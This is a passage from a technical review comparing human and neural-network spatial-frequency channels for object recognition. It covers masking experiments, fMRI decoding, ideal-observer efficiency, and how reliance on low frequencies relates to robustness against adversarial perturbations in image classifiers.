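The correlations that did appear do not match those of 2023, when the more robust adversarially trained networks had higher peak sensitivity. Here the correlation with accuracy under attack was −0.43 across all networks and not significant among the adversarially trained ones. Within that group, the correlation with accuracy on ordinary photographs was 0.81. This may mostly reflect the loss of accuracy that strong adversarial training causes, since the group's six networks with values below 1.00 are all among its seven least accurate.

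### Whether any one property predicts robustness

Gavrikov and Keuper compared the channel with three other ways in which networks differ from people: shape bias, low-frequency bias and high-frequency bias. Low-frequency bias is a network's accuracy on pictures that keep only the frequencies below a cutoff, divided by its accuracy on unfiltered pictures. High-frequency bias is the same ratio for pictures that keep only the frequencies above the cutoff. Both are averaged over cutoffs from about 11 to 45 cycles per image. The table gives Gavrikov and Keuper's rank correlations, with a dash where a correlation was not significant.

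| Property | Ordinary pictures | Corrupted or hard | Changed style | Attack, all 48 | Attack, 15 adversarially trained | Attack, other 33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth | −0.72 | −0.76 | −0.31 | 0.49 | 0.65 | – |
| Centre frequency | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Peak noise sensitivity | 0.30 | – | – | −0.43 | – | −0.39 |
| Shape bias | −0.76 | −0.53 | – | 0.47 | – | – |
| Low-frequency bias | – | – | 0.29 | 0.73 | – | 0.53 |
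| High-frequency bias | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.53 | −0.40 | −0.59 | 0.53 |

No property predicts all four kinds of performance in the same direction. Low-frequency bias is the best predictor of resistance to attack, but it does not correlate significantly with accuracy on ordinary or corrupted pictures.

Shape bias predicts resistance to attack only when the two groups of networks are pooled. Among the adversarially trained networks, accuracy under attack rises until shape bias is about 0.5 and then falls. Preferring shape to texture is not enough to protect a network, since the most shape-biased of the 48, trained only on stylised pictures, has the lowest accuracy under attack, at 12 per cent.

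Gavrikov and Keuper also found that, among the 48 networks, those with wider channels tended to have more shape bias, with a correlation of 0.62. This reverses the 2023 trend, in which narrower channels went with more shape bias. Adversarial training increases both channel width and shape bias, but it isn't the only reason for the correlation, which is still about 0.45 in the published values when adversarially trained networks are excluded. The ten networks with newer training recipes have some of the narrowest channels in the set and shape biases of only 0.13 to 0.21. The 2023 trend may therefore be largely due to differences between architectures, such as the stronger shape bias of vision transformers.

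The high-frequency results make it unclear what the widest channels mean. In the masking test, strongly adversarially trained networks are sensitive to noise at nearly every frequency, including high ones. Yet their high-frequency bias is 0.00, meaning they recognise almost nothing once a filter has removed the coarse structure. Fine noise may disrupt these networks without their using fine detail for recognition. But the filtering test also has a weakness, because high-pass pictures are nearly uniform grey and these networks cope worst with low contrast.

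## The human channel measured again, in behaviour and in the brain

The measured human channel, like a network's, depends heavily on the version of the test. Subramanian, Tünçok and colleagues (2026), in *An increasingly efficient narrowband object-recognition channel along the ventral stream*, reanalysed the answers of the 14 volunteers from the 2023 experiment. They found a channel 1.5 octaves wide near 19 cycles per image, whereas the 2023 paper had reported 1.0 octave and 39.6 cycles per image. The width changed because of a new fitting rule, and the position probably changed because of the frequency labels on the noise.

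### A width that ignores general sensitivity

In 2023 the researchers rounded each threshold to a whole-number level, fitted a Gaussian curve to the seven levels and measured its width at half its height. The new rule skips the rounding and fits one model to the answers at every noise strength and frequency. In this model, noise of standard deviation *σ* at frequency *f* passes through a channel whose sensitivity is a Gaussian in octaves, with centre *μ* and spread *w*:

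*S*(*f*) = e^(−(log₂ *f* − log₂ *μ*)²/(2*w*²)).

The amount of noise that gets through is *D* = *σS*(*f*). The model converts *D* into a neural response that levels off in strong noise, then converts that response into the probability of a correct answer.

Frequency affects the prediction only through *D*. Accuracy therefore falls to half its noise-free level at the same value of *D* in every band. If that value is *D*₀, the noise power that halves accuracy is

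Θ(*f*) = (*D*₀/*S*(*f*))² = *D*₀² e^((log₂ *f* − log₂ *μ*)²/*w*²).

The width is the distance between the two frequencies at which this power is twice its minimum. That distance is 2*w*√(ln 2), or 1.67*w*, so a width of 1.5 octaves means that *w* is 0.90. The width does not depend on *D*₀, so an observer four times as sensitive to noise at every frequency gets the same width. The 2023 rule would have made that observer's channel look wider.

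Both widths are compatible with the 2023 thresholds. As reconstructed from the published curve, those thresholds were level 2 in the bands labelled 28 and 56 cycles per image and level 0 elsewhere. A channel 1.5 octaves wide by the new rule, centred between those two bands, gives the same seven levels if its lowest threshold is between 0.04 and 0.07. Any channel up to 2.0 octaves wide can also give these levels, with a suitable lowest threshold. The new figure is more trustworthy because it uses all the accuracies. It is also close to the 1.6 octaves that Majaj and colleagues found for letters, which lends some support to the claim that people use an equally wide channel for letters and photographs.

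Subramanian and colleagues compare the revised human width with a network width of around four octaves, but the network figure comes from the old rule, so the two are not directly comparable. ResNet-50's width can be roughly converted to the new rule. Each level on the 2023 scale doubles the noise's standard deviation, so doubling the noise's power is a change of half a level. ResNet-50's published curve drops by half a level at 0.94 octaves on either side of its peak, so its channel is about 1.9 octaves wide by the new rule. This is close to the average of about two octaves reported in *Characterizing critical bands and absolute efficiency of neural networks using ideal observers*.

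ResNet-50's channel is still broader than the human one, mostly in its outer parts, a difference in shape that a single width in octaves does not capture. At 1.5 octaves from the centre, people tolerate 16 times as much noise power as they do at the centre, but ResNet-50 tolerates only about 5 times as much. At 2 octaves, the fitted curves give about 140 times for people and 12 times for the network, although the human figure lies beyond the strongest noise the volunteers saw.

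### Where the channel lies

The new fitting rule can't have moved the centre from 39.6 to 19 cycles per image. If the reconstructed levels are right, people tolerated less noise in the band labelled 56 than in the band labelled 14. A curve that is symmetrical in octaves and higher at 56 than at 14 must be centred above 28, their midpoint on that scale. To get a centre of 19 from the same answers, the researchers must have assigned lower frequencies to the same noise.

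The two papers' demonstrations differ in the same direction. The boundary between recognisable and unrecognisable pictures typically peaked at 28 to 56 cycles per image in the 2023 version but peaks at 14 in the new one. Yet Subramanian and colleagues list the same seven band centres as before, from 1.75 to 112, and do not explain the change.

The way the noise was made suggests an explanation. The 2023 code used the image-processing library pyrtools, according to software notes reproduced by Ecosyste.ms. The noise bands are levels of a Laplacian pyramid. As pyrtools' *Image pyramid tutorial* explains, a program builds the pyramid by blurring the picture and subtracting the blurred copy from the original, which leaves only the finest detail. It then halves the blurred copy's width and height and repeats the process to get the next level.

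In a picture 224 pixels wide, the finest level covers roughly 56 to 112 cycles per image. The 2023 supplement gives a range twice as high for this noise, 112 to 224. Subramanian and colleagues report that a Fourier analysis confirmed this higher range, but they probably doubled the frequency scale by mistake. The octave from 56 to 112 is centred at 79, half an octave below the label of 112.

The pyramid's blur is also gentle, so each band extends to lower frequencies than an ideal octave-wide band would. If the researchers used the library's default five-point blur and rebuilt each band as the tutorial does, a rough calculation suggests that the noise is strongest at 22 to 26 cycles per image in the band labelled 56, and at 10 to 12 in the band labelled 28. Halfway between the two bands would then be 15 to 18, close to the revised 19. If so, the labels are about an octave too high, and the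 behavioural results are no reason to move the channel.

The same calculation makes each noise band somewhat wider than an octave, which would make every measured channel look a little wider than it is. The tutorial also warns that shrinking the copies creates false frequencies. These cancel when a program adds all the levels back together, but they can be a serious problem in work that uses one level by itself, as a masking experiment does.

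Any correction to the labels also applies to the networks. If the human centre moves to 19, ResNet-50's moves to about 19 too. Comparing the revised human centre with the networks' old ones would wrongly suggest that networks rely on finer detail than humans do.

The labelling error also matters to anyone who wants to build the human channel into a network. A 1.5-octave filter centred on 39.6 cycles per image passes frequencies from 24 to 67, while one centred on 19 passes 11 to 32, so the two overlap only between 24 and 32. The noisy pictures from 2023 are public, and computing their frequency content would show which centre is right.

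### Backgrounds and picture size

Photographs, unlike letters on a blank page, have backgrounds. Subramanian, Majaj and Pelli (2024), in *Influence of background on the spatial-frequency channel for object recognition*, tested whether the background narrows the channel. A dog on a lawn shares many spatial frequencies with the grass. If people separate the dog from the lawn using frequencies the grass lacks, removing the lawn should let them use others too. The researchers measured the channel for the same 16 categories with and without backgrounds, and its median width rose from 1 octave to roughly 1.5 when the backgrounds were removed.

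This result is suggestive at best. The increase is no larger than the gap between the two fitting rules applied to the same answers, and it is about equal to the standard deviation of 0.54 octaves among the volunteers in 2023. The abstract gives neither the number of people tested nor a margin of error. If the effect is real, it complicates the 2026 paper's statement that the channel's narrowness reflects a constraint of the visual system rather than a property of natural images. The visual system could still set an upper limit on the channel's width, while the background determines how much of that width is useful.

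The online experiment also did not control the size of the pictures on the retina. Yancy and colleagues controlled it by showing the 1,050 test photographs through square openings 3, 6 or 12 degrees across. Seven people saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, which gave them little time to look around it. The channel was again about 1.5 octaves wide, and its centre followed the two-thirds power law known from studies of letters.

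Under that law, enlarging a picture from 3 to 12 degrees lowers the channel's frequency 2.5-fold in cycles per degree and raises it 1.6-fold in cycles per image. In cycles per image, the frequency would stay the same if the channel were tied to the picture and rise fourfold if it were tied to the retina. It would double if the exponent were one half, which is close to the value Chung and colleagues derived for letters from the eye's uneven sensitivity. A 1.6-fold rise and a twofold rise differ by only a third of an octave. The experiment is unlikely to separate the two explanations, because it tested seven people with noise bands an octave apart and the exponent has no published margin of error.

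The law also shows that the 2023 experiment's lack of control over how large the pictures appeared had a limited effect. If one volunteer saw them at twice the size that another did, their channel centres would differ by only a third of an octave. The abstract must be wrong to list noise bands from 0.2 to 14 cycles per image, because these all lie below the revised centre of 19 and could not have located the peak. The unit was probably cycles per degree.

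### Ten people in a scanner

Behavioural tests measure the channel of the whole person but don't show where in the brain it arises. To find out, Subramanian and colleagues combined critical-band masking with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks the changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. The scanner measures these changes in small blocks of the brain called voxels, here 2 millimetres across.

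They followed the ventral stream, the pathway that supports object recognition. It runs from V1 through V2, V3 and V4 to ventral temporal cortex, on the underside of the brain, where different patches respond most to faces, bodies or places.

Ten people saw ten photographs, each from a different one of the 2023 categories, at the same low contrast and with the same seven noise bands and four noise strengths. Each of the 280 combinations of photograph and noise appeared three times, and each clean photograph 19 times. The participants also saw each kind of noise on plain grey, nine times in all but one case. Every picture lasted three seconds, with a one-second gap before the next.

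The pictures were about 11 degrees wide, assuming each picture pixel filled one projector pixel. The participants watched a dot at the centre of the screen and pressed a button whenever it changed colour, without having to recognise anything.

The researchers first measured how strongly noise alone activated each area, averaged over the voxels that respond to the central 6 degrees of vision. They then used a decoder, a program that guesses from brain activity which photograph the person was looking at. The decoder works in three steps:

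1. Average the responses to each clean photograph, voxel by voxel, to get ten typical patterns of activity.
2. Take the pattern from a single noisy presentation and calculate its correlation with each of the ten.
3. Answer with the photograph whose typical pattern correlates best.

When the test picture is clean, the decoder leaves that presentation out of the average, because otherwise it would compare the response partly with itself. Guessing would give 10 per cent correct.

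Correlation does not depend on the overall level of activity. Suppose an area has three voxels, whose typical responses are 3, 1 and 2 to the dog and 1, 3 and 2 to the truck. A noisy presentation gives 5.5, 4.5 and 5. Every voxel is more active than in either typical pattern, but the first still responds most and the second least. The correlation is 1 with the dog and −1 with the truck, so the decoder classifies the response as "dog". Noise therefore impairs decoding only when it changes the pattern across voxels, not when it raises activity evenly across the area.

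Subramanian and colleagues calculated a recognition band for each area from the decoder's accuracy, using the new rule for behaviour. They defined noise tolerance as the noise power that halves the decoder's accuracy at the most harmful frequency.

| Measure | V1 | Ventral temporal cortex | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width of the response to noise alone (octaves) | 2 | 5 | – |
| Width of the recognition band (octaves) | about 2 | about 2 | 1.5 |
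| Noise power needed to match the response to a photograph (V1 = 1) | 1 | 256 | – |
| Noise tolerance (V1 = 1) | 1 | 8 | above 8 |

The response to noise alone covered a steadily wider range of frequencies along the pathway and shifted towards lower ones. The recognition band stayed about 2 octaves wide and centred on 19 cycles per image in every area. In V1, the noise that produced the strongest response also harmed decoding most. In ventral temporal cortex, the curves for response and for harm to decoding differed greatly, so noise at many frequencies produced some response without hiding which photograph the person was seeing.

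Subramanian and colleagues used different rules for the two widths, which exaggerates the contrast. For the response to noise, they took the full width of the Gaussian at half its height, which is 2.35*w*, whereas the recognition rule gives 1.67*w*. By the recognition rule, the response to noise would still widen considerably, from about 1.4 octaves to 3.5, while the recognition band hardly changes.

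Before they scanned anyone, Ozcelik, Subramanian and colleagues had found the same constant width in *Revealing spatial-frequency channels in an ensemble encoding model of human fMRI*, using a model that predicts the responses of visual areas to pictures. They counted how often the predicted response to a noisy picture correlated better with the response to its clean original than with the responses to other pictures. The channel was one octave wide from V1 to V4 and in the areas that respond most to particular categories. In the later scans, the width was also constant across areas, but it was about two octaves.

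### What the scans can establish

Subramanian and colleagues conclude that V1 sets the width of the recognition channel and that later areas progressively remove noise from the signal. The constant band supports this, since later areas don't need to narrow a channel that is already narrow in V1. The participants' task also suggests that the band is narrow even when people don't attend to a picture or try to name it. However, each participant saw every photograph about a hundred times, so the pictures had become very familiar.

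A decoder that reads a scan has much less information than the brain does, because each voxel pools the activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons that prefer many different frequencies. Outside the 2-octave band, V1 may therefore carry usable detail that the scanner can't pick up and that later areas discard. If so, some of the frequency selection would happen after V1. The decoder also identified ten particular photographs, which it could do from the layout of light and dark alone, so a band measured this way in V1 is not necessarily the band used for recognising dogs or trucks.

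Changing the size of a picture tests the idea that V1 sets the channel. If V1's overall tuning fixed the band, the band should stay at about the same number of cycles per degree as the picture grows, but Yancy and colleagues found that it moves. However, larger pictures also reach parts of V1 that serve peripheral vision and prefer coarser patterns, which might explain some or all of the movement. Subramanian and colleagues scanned people at only one picture size, so they could not check whether V1's response and the recognition band move together.

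The 256-fold rise in the noise needed to match the response to a photograph is an extrapolation, because the strongest noise tested had only 64 times the power of the weakest. At least one of the two thresholds used to calculate the ratio therefore lies outside the tested range. The direction of the change is more certain, because V1 responded more to noise than to photographs and ventral temporal cortex did the opposite.

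The eightfold rise in noise tolerance fits within the tested range, but it may depend on the decoder's accuracy without noise. Suppose the decoder identifies 90 per cent of the clean photographs from V1 and 40 per cent from ventral temporal cortex. Halving these scores gives thresholds of 45 and 20 per cent. Since guessing gives 10 per cent, V1 reaches its threshold after losing 45 of its 80 points above chance, and ventral temporal cortex after losing 20 of its 30. The area with the lower starting score has to lose a larger share of its information, which makes it look more tolerant. Measuring scores relative to chance instead of zero would remove this bias.

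Subramanian and colleagues point out that the online volunteers chose among 16 categories with many photographs in each, which is harder than telling ten familiar photographs apart. On the easier task, people would probably tolerate even more noise, so the gap between their tolerance and that of the decoder in ventral temporal cortex may be larger than it seems.

### From the brain to robust networks

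Subramanian and colleagues suggest that this arrangement, an early narrow channel followed by noise removal, may explain why human vision is more robust than machine vision. On their account, using only a narrow band loses useful information but makes human vision more robust.

They didn't test this proposal on any network, and the existing evidence from networks gives it little support. VOneResNet-50 did not have a narrow channel despite its V1-like first stage, and the networks that Shao and colleagues trained to rely more on the human band became less robust. Neither result isolates the combination of a narrow channel with later denoising, so that combination could still help.

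The scans also tested random noise, not adversarial perturbations. Areas that suppress random noise might also suppress an adversarial perturbation, but if they respond to it as part of an object, they might pass it on or even strengthen it. An eightfold gain in tolerance of random noise gives no estimate of either effect.

Subramanian and colleagues also contrast the brain with networks trained to match pictures with captions or to resist adversarial attacks. They argue that such training makes a network "blind to the perturbation", because it forces the network to represent a noisy picture and its clean original identically, while the brain "does not completely suppress the 'fog' to see the 'car'". In Gavrikov's tests, however, adversarial training made ResNet-50 worse at recognising pictures in uniform noise, which does not fit this description.

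Their own scans also make the contrast between the brain and the networks less sharp. They checked whether the response to a noisy photograph equals the sum of the responses to the photograph and the noise. In V1 it nearly did. In ventral temporal cortex, adding a photograph greatly reduced the response to noise, especially at frequencies inside the recognition band. The brain therefore does much of what they attribute to the networks, and any difference is one of degree. Running the same test on successive layers of a network would measure that difference.

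## What a perfect decision-maker would use: ideal observers against networks

Subramanian and colleagues think the human channel excludes some useful information but is more robust as a result. If so, a network's wider channel may be an advantage under ordinary conditions, because it lets the network use more of the picture. To find out how much of a picture is useful, researchers compare people and networks with an ideal observer, which makes the best possible use of the picture.

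### How an ideal observer works

In *Human Efficiency for Recognizing and Detecting Low-pass Filtered Objects*, Braje, Tjan and Legge (1995) programmed an ideal observer to name four solids: a wedge, a cone, a cylinder and a pyramid. Each could appear in eight views, and the program stored all 32 images. When given one of these images in random noise, it calculated how probable each stored image was, added up the eight probabilities for each solid and chose the solid with the highest total. Choosing the solid in the single most probable image would cause more errors. For example, if one view of the cone has a probability of 0.3 and two views of the wedge have 0.25 each, the wedge is the better answer.

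Efficiency is the ideal observer's threshold energy divided by the tested observer's, where energy is squared contrast times area. An observer with an efficiency of 4 per cent therefore needs 25 times as much energy as the ideal observer, or five times the contrast. Braje and Tjan served as their own subjects, and their efficiencies were between 3 and 4 per cent for both line drawings and silhouettes. In *Human efficiency for recognizing 3-D objects in luminance noise* (1995), Tjan, Braje and colleagues found efficiencies of 3 to 8 per cent with the same solids.

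Comparing people with an ideal observer separates the information in a picture from a person's ability to use it. In *Identification of band-pass filtered letters and faces by human and ideal observers*, Gold, Bennett and Sekuler (1999) showed people ten familiar faces, filtered to one octave-wide band at a time. One person could identify the faces only in the band centred on 8.8 cycles per face, and another only in that band and the one centred on 17.5. The ideal observer could identify them in all seven bands, so people failed because of limits in their vision, not a lack of information.

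### Why an ideal observer ignores a noisy band

Suppose an observer must decide which of two known pictures is present in Gaussian noise, whose values follow a bell curve. Abbey, Samuelson and colleagues (2023) describe the best strategy in *Discrimination tasks in simulated low-dose CT noise*, where they use it as a standard for people reading simulated lung scans. Let Δ(*f*) be the difference between the two pictures at frequency *f*, and *N*(*f*) the noise power there. The observer multiplies the noisy image at each frequency by the weight Δ(*f*)/*N*(*f*), adds up the results and compares the total with a cutoff.

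The average total differs between the two pictures by the sum of |Δ(*f*)|²/*N*(*f*). The variance of the total is the sum of each squared weight times the noise power, which works out to the same quantity. Discriminability, *d*′, is the difference in averages divided by the standard deviation, so

*d*′² = Σ |Δ(*f*)|²/*N*(*f*).

The ideal observer's *d*′² is the sum, over all frequencies, of the difference energy divided by the noise power. Suppose the pictures differ by 4 units of energy in a coarse band and 4 in a fine band, and the noise power is 1 in both. Then *d*′² is 8, and the observer is right 92 per cent of the time if both pictures are equally likely. Raising the noise in the fine band to 100 cuts that band's contribution from 4 to 0.04, and accuracy drops to 84 per cent. Raising it to a million barely lowers accuracy further, because the observer already gives the fine band hardly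 any weight.

If the coarse band had no noise, its contribution would be infinite, and the observer would never make a mistake, however strong the noise in the fine band. Abbey and colleagues kept some noise at the lowest frequencies of their scans partly to avoid this. A masking test of an ideal observer therefore needs some noise at every frequency. For example, it could add weak white noise across the whole picture and extra noise in the band under test.

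The 2023 test of people and networks added noise to only one frequency band at a time. An ideal observer with the test pictures in memory would hardly ever have failed it, because it would have switched to the clean frequencies. The channels measured in people and in networks are therefore both signs of inefficiency.

### Five ideal observers and 18 networks

Anne Peiris, Jaykishan Patel and Richard Murray of York University in Toronto tested whether the networks' wide channels are a shortcoming or a sign that networks use more of the useful frequencies. The only account of their experiment so far is a 2026 conference abstract, *Characterizing critical bands and absolute efficiency of neural networks using ideal observers*.

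Peiris and colleagues gave five ideal observers the same 1,000-category task as the 18 networks, with 50 ImageNet pictures per category. Each network came from a different family of architectures in the software library PyTorch. The networks' channels averaged about two octaves wide, but the ideal observers' channels were low-pass. Noise harmed the ideal observers most at the lowest frequencies, and the harm fell off as 1/*f*. The researchers conclude that networks do not use the full range of informative frequencies.

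In a typical photograph, the amplitude at each frequency falls roughly as 1/*f*, so the power falls as 1/*f*². But each octave covers four times as much of the two-dimensional frequency plane as the octave below it, so every octave holds about the same energy. When the photograph is shown in white noise, every octave is therefore about equally useful to an ideal observer, and coarse structure is not necessarily the most informative despite its higher amplitude.

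When a noise band moves up an octave, it also covers four times the area in the frequency plane, so noise of a fixed standard deviation has a quarter of the power at each frequency. Its standard deviation must double to do the same harm. Sensitivity to the noise's standard deviation would therefore fall as 1/*f* even if all octaves were equally informative. It is unclear from the abstract which scale the curve uses.

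In a separate analysis with white noise, the networks' efficiency was about 7 in 100,000, so they needed about 14,000 times as much signal energy as the ideal observers, or about 120 times the contrast. If an ideal observer could barely classify a picture at a contrast of 0.1 per cent, a network would need 12 per cent in the same noise.

Much of this gap probably comes from the ideal observers' memory. If they work in the standard way, they store all 50,000 test pictures exactly, whereas the networks had to classify pictures they had never seen. A rough calculation shows how much this helps. It treats the pictures as unrelated patterns of 224 by 224 grey pixels and measures the strength of picture and noise by their standard deviations. An observer with every picture stored would find the right one half the time when the picture was only 2 per cent as strong as the noise, a level at which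 a person would almost certainly see only noise. A network needing 120 times that contrast would need a picture about twice as strong as the noise, which is unimpressive but plausible.

*Computer Vision and Its Relationship to Cognitive Science* (2026) also explains that ideal observers usually outperform people because they know how the images were generated. It calls trained networks "approximate ideal observers", but the approximation can be very poor in noise the networks were not trained on, as an efficiency of 7 in 100,000 shows.

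Training for the task can close much of the gap. In *A convolutional neural network reaches optimal sensitivity for detecting some, but not all, patterns*, Reith and Wandell (2019) found that a network matched the ideal observer for some known patterns in noise but needed about five times the contrast to detect others, an efficiency of about 4 per cent.

The human efficiencies of 3 to 8 per cent do not show that people are hundreds of times as efficient as networks, because they are for four solids and 32 images. In the rough calculation above, a person who needed a photograph half as strong as the noise would have an efficiency of only 0.14 per cent. Peiris and colleagues report no human efficiency for their task. Efficiency also depends on the type of noise. Conrey and Gold (2009) found that people were most efficient at recognising objects and small gratings in low-pass noise, less so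 in white noise and least in high-pass noise.

### Where the two groups disagree

Subramanian and colleagues put the networks' channels at around four octaves, twice the width that Peiris and colleagues found. The difference more likely comes from the rule for measuring width than from the number of categories. ResNet-50's channel also shrinks to about two octaves under the rule that gives people 1.5, and Gavrikov and Keuper still found wide channels when they also used all 1,000 categories. The abstract doesn't give its rule or its accuracy criterion, and the choice of networks may matter too. If two octaves can be compared directly with the human 1.5, networks' channels are only a third wider than people's, and width can explain much less of how networks differ from people.

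The groups also differ over whether networks resemble ideal observers. Subramanian and colleagues write that networks, like ideal observers, use a broad range of frequencies for many tasks. Networks do use a broader range than people, but their sensitivity drops at the lowest frequencies, as people's does, whereas ideal observers are most sensitive there. Braje and colleagues found the same weakness in people viewing their solids. When heavy blur left only very coarse light and dark areas, people's efficiency fell almost to zero, while the ideal observer could still use those areas.

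Ignoring coarse structure may be sensible for an observer that has to recognise new pictures. The layout of light and dark can pick out one stored photograph from 50,000 without helping to tell whether a new photograph shows a dog. An ideal observer for new photographs might also be less sensitive at low frequencies, but building one would require an exact description of how the pictures in each category vary, which nobody has. The low-pass result therefore shows which frequencies distinguish these particular pictures, but is weaker evidence about which distinguish categories.

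### What a narrow channel costs and what it could gain

No term in the sum for *d*′² can be negative, so discarding a band never helps an ideal observer, but the loss is modest. A picture 224 pixels wide holds about seven octaves. If all are equally useful, an otherwise ideal observer confined to two of them needs 3.5 times the energy, and one confined to 1.5 octaves needs 4.7 times. A channel two octaves wide would therefore account for very little of the networks' 14,000-fold shortfall. Most of it must come from how networks use the frequencies inside their channels and from their not having the test pictures in memory.

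A filter that only weakens some frequencies doesn't discard any information by itself, because it weakens signal and noise equally. Braje and colleagues therefore had to add more noise after their simulated observer's band-pass filter before the filter had any effect. The simulated observer then named silhouettes more efficiently than it detected them, as people did. The filter improved recognition only relative to detection, which Braje and colleagues describe as enhancing recognition at the expense of detection. The filtered observer could not outperform the unfiltered ideal observer at either task.

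A narrow channel can help an observer that does not adjust its weights to the noise. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the two earlier pictures, which differ by 4 units of energy in each band.

| Observer | Noise power 1 in both bands | Noise power 100 in the coarse band | Noise power 100 in the fine band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal, adjusts its weights | 92 | 84 | 84 |
| Uses both bands, fixed weights | 92 | 58 | 58 |
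| Uses only the coarse band | 84 | 54 | 84 |

The narrow observer does far better than the broad observer with fixed weights when there is strong noise in the fine band, and slightly worse when the strong noise is in the coarse band. Narrowing helps only if the noise usually falls outside the band the observer keeps, and an attacker with access to the weights can put the noise inside that band.

Narrowing can even make the observer easier for such an attacker to fool. In white noise, the ideal observer's boundary lies midway between the two pictures, so the smallest perturbation that moves a clean picture across it has an L2 size of half the distance between the pictures as the observer receives them. This is √8/2, or 1.41, for the observer that uses both bands and √4/2, or 1, for the one that uses only the coarse band, so a perturbation 29 per cent smaller is enough to fool the narrower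 observer.

The result can reverse if the observer relies too heavily on one band. Suppose the difference between the pictures has a tenth of the amplitude in the fine band that it has in the coarse band, but the observer weights both bands equally. The smallest perturbation that causes an error is then 0.78, and ignoring the fine band raises it to 1. The best weights would raise it very slightly further, so the gain comes from correcting a bad weighting, and using a narrow channel is only one way to do that.

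Abbey and colleagues' experiment shows that a filter can help imperfect observers although it adds no information. Six people judged simulated lung lesions in noise that was strongest at high frequencies, and the images were smoothed by various amounts. On average, their efficiency was 51 per cent higher with the strongest smoothing than with none. The observers also partly undid the smoothing by giving more weight to the frequencies it had weakened. A network might likewise partly undo a filter that weakens frequencies without removing them.

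So if narrowing a network's channel makes it more robust, the cause must be something other than better use of the available information, such as less reliance on fragile cues. That explanation is plausible for fine detail, because photographs differ very little at any single high frequency, and a network that weights those frequencies heavily would be easy to mislead. It is less plausible for coarse structure, where photographs differ most, and in the 2023 measurements more of the networks' extra width lay at frequencies below the human channel than above it.

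## Blurring and filtering the test images instead of adding noise

Several groups have blurred the images a network receives to stop it from relying on fine detail. Their results are not directly comparable with those of critical-band masking, because filtering shows only which frequencies are enough for recognition. In people, the two methods can give very different frequency bands.

### One observer, two answers

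Sign language shows how this can happen. Riedl and Sperling (1988) filtered small videos of single American Sign Language signs and showed them to deaf people fluent in the language. They adjusted the filters to split the videos into four spatial-frequency bands, each highly intelligible by itself, so much of the information was repeated across the bands. If viewers of the unfiltered video used only one band, masking would reveal a single narrow channel, even though filtering shows that viewers can use any of the four.

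Results for letters are similar. In Gold and colleagues' experiment, two people named letters filtered to a single octave. Their efficiency was about the same as for unfiltered letters, and it was nearly constant for bands centred anywhere from 2.2 to 35 cycles per letter height, a range of four octaves. This could reflect either a broad, fixed channel or a narrow one that the observer shifts to match the letter's band. Another test suggests the channel is narrow. One person named letters filtered to two octaves, both in white noise and in noise that covered only the letter's band. Removing the noise outside that band made almost no difference, whereas it should have helped if a broad channel had been letting that noise in.

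Removing the noise outside the face's own two-octave band made the same person 1.6 to 2.5 times as efficient, which suggests that the face channel is wider than two octaves. Yet people could identify faces from only one or two of the single-octave bands. In these experiments, then, filtering made the letter channel look broad and the face channel narrow, while the noise test suggested the reverse. But when Hall and colleagues used low-pass and high-pass filters, their estimate of the letter channel was narrower with filtered letters than with filtered noise.

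### Earlier comparisons of people and machines

In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) tested 52 networks and 90 people on 17 sets of altered pictures. Gavrikov later used the same sets to test adversarially trained networks. Each picture shown to people was 3 degrees wide and appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern that limited further processing. They then chose among the 16 categories. People outperformed the networks when a low-pass filter had removed the fine detail, but the better networks outperformed people when a high-pass filter had removed the coarse structure.

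*Training for object recognition with increasing spatial frequency* reports a similar gap in a task with ten categories. People still recognised the most blurred pictures fairly well, whereas a network trained only on sharp pictures did very poorly.

These results seem to conflict with the 2023 masking experiment, in which coarse noise harmed networks more than it harmed people. If networks rely more on coarse structure, they should also recognise blurred images better than people do. The two findings could both hold if networks need coarse and fine detail together, or if coarse noise disrupts later stages of their processing. The high-pass comparison also put people at a disadvantage, because they see fine patterns less well in brief displays.

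A face-recognition system from 2006 seemed to work best in a human-like band. In *Face Recognition in the Machine Reveals Properties of Human Face Recognition*, Keil, Lapedriza and colleagues started with more than 25 photographs of each of 20 people, faded out the hair and shoulders, and shrank the pictures step by step. At each size they used three measures to calculate how well the pictures of different people separated. One compares the differences between people's average pictures with the variation among pictures of the same person. All three measures peaked when the pictures were about 22 pixels square, which Keil and colleagues equate to roughly 8 to 10 cycles per face. They put the human band at 10 to 15 cycles per face and concluded that it follows from properties of faces themselves.

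The peak may partly reflect the sample size, though. A picture 22 pixels square has 484 pixels, and the 20 people supplied between 520 and 640 pictures. Two of the measures divide by an estimate of how one person's pictures vary across all the pixels, which becomes unstable when there are about as many pixels as pictures. The third measure, as Keil and colleagues describe it, doesn't use that estimate and peaked at the same size, so this instability may not explain the whole result.

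### Low frequencies and resistance to attack

In *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information*, Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues (2023) found a preference for low frequencies in networks that were already robust, then tested whether blurring pictures could protect a network from attack. None of the earlier comparisons used blurring for this purpose.

They began with two networks trained to produce brain-like responses. One sorted grey pictures from CIFAR-10, a set of 32-pixel-wide pictures in ten categories. It was also trained to treat pictures as similar or different in the same way as V1 in mice. The other sorted pictures from a reduced version of ImageNet and learned to predict V1 responses in monkeys.

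For each test picture, Li and colleagues searched for the smallest perturbation that made the network give a particular wrong answer. The mouse training raised the average size of this perturbation from 1.34 to 3.09 grey levels out of 255, and the monkey training raised it from 1.93 to 2.64. A smaller perturbation might be enough if any wrong answer counted.

Li and colleagues examined the perturbations to find out which frequencies the networks relied on. They calculated the half-power frequency, below which half of a perturbation's power lies. It was about 10 cycles per image for the mouse-trained network and 14 for an ordinary one. For the monkey-trained network, it was only 3 per cent lower than for its ordinary counterpart.

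They also made hybrid images, which combine the low frequencies of one picture with the high frequencies of a picture from another category. As the dividing frequency rises, the hybrid contains more of the first picture, and at some point the network is equally likely to name either category. A network that relies more on low frequencies reaches this point at a lower dividing frequency. The mouse-trained network reached it at 5.9 cycles per image and the ordinary one at 8.4.

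Li and colleagues then compared 17 networks trained on colour pictures from CIFAR-10, including some trained against adversarial attacks or common corruptions. The smallest successful perturbations had lower frequencies for every robust network than for the ordinary networks. This fits the results for the 48 ResNet-50s, in which low-frequency bias was the best predictor of resistance to attack. But the comparison doesn't show that relying on low frequencies makes a network robust, because training could produce both.

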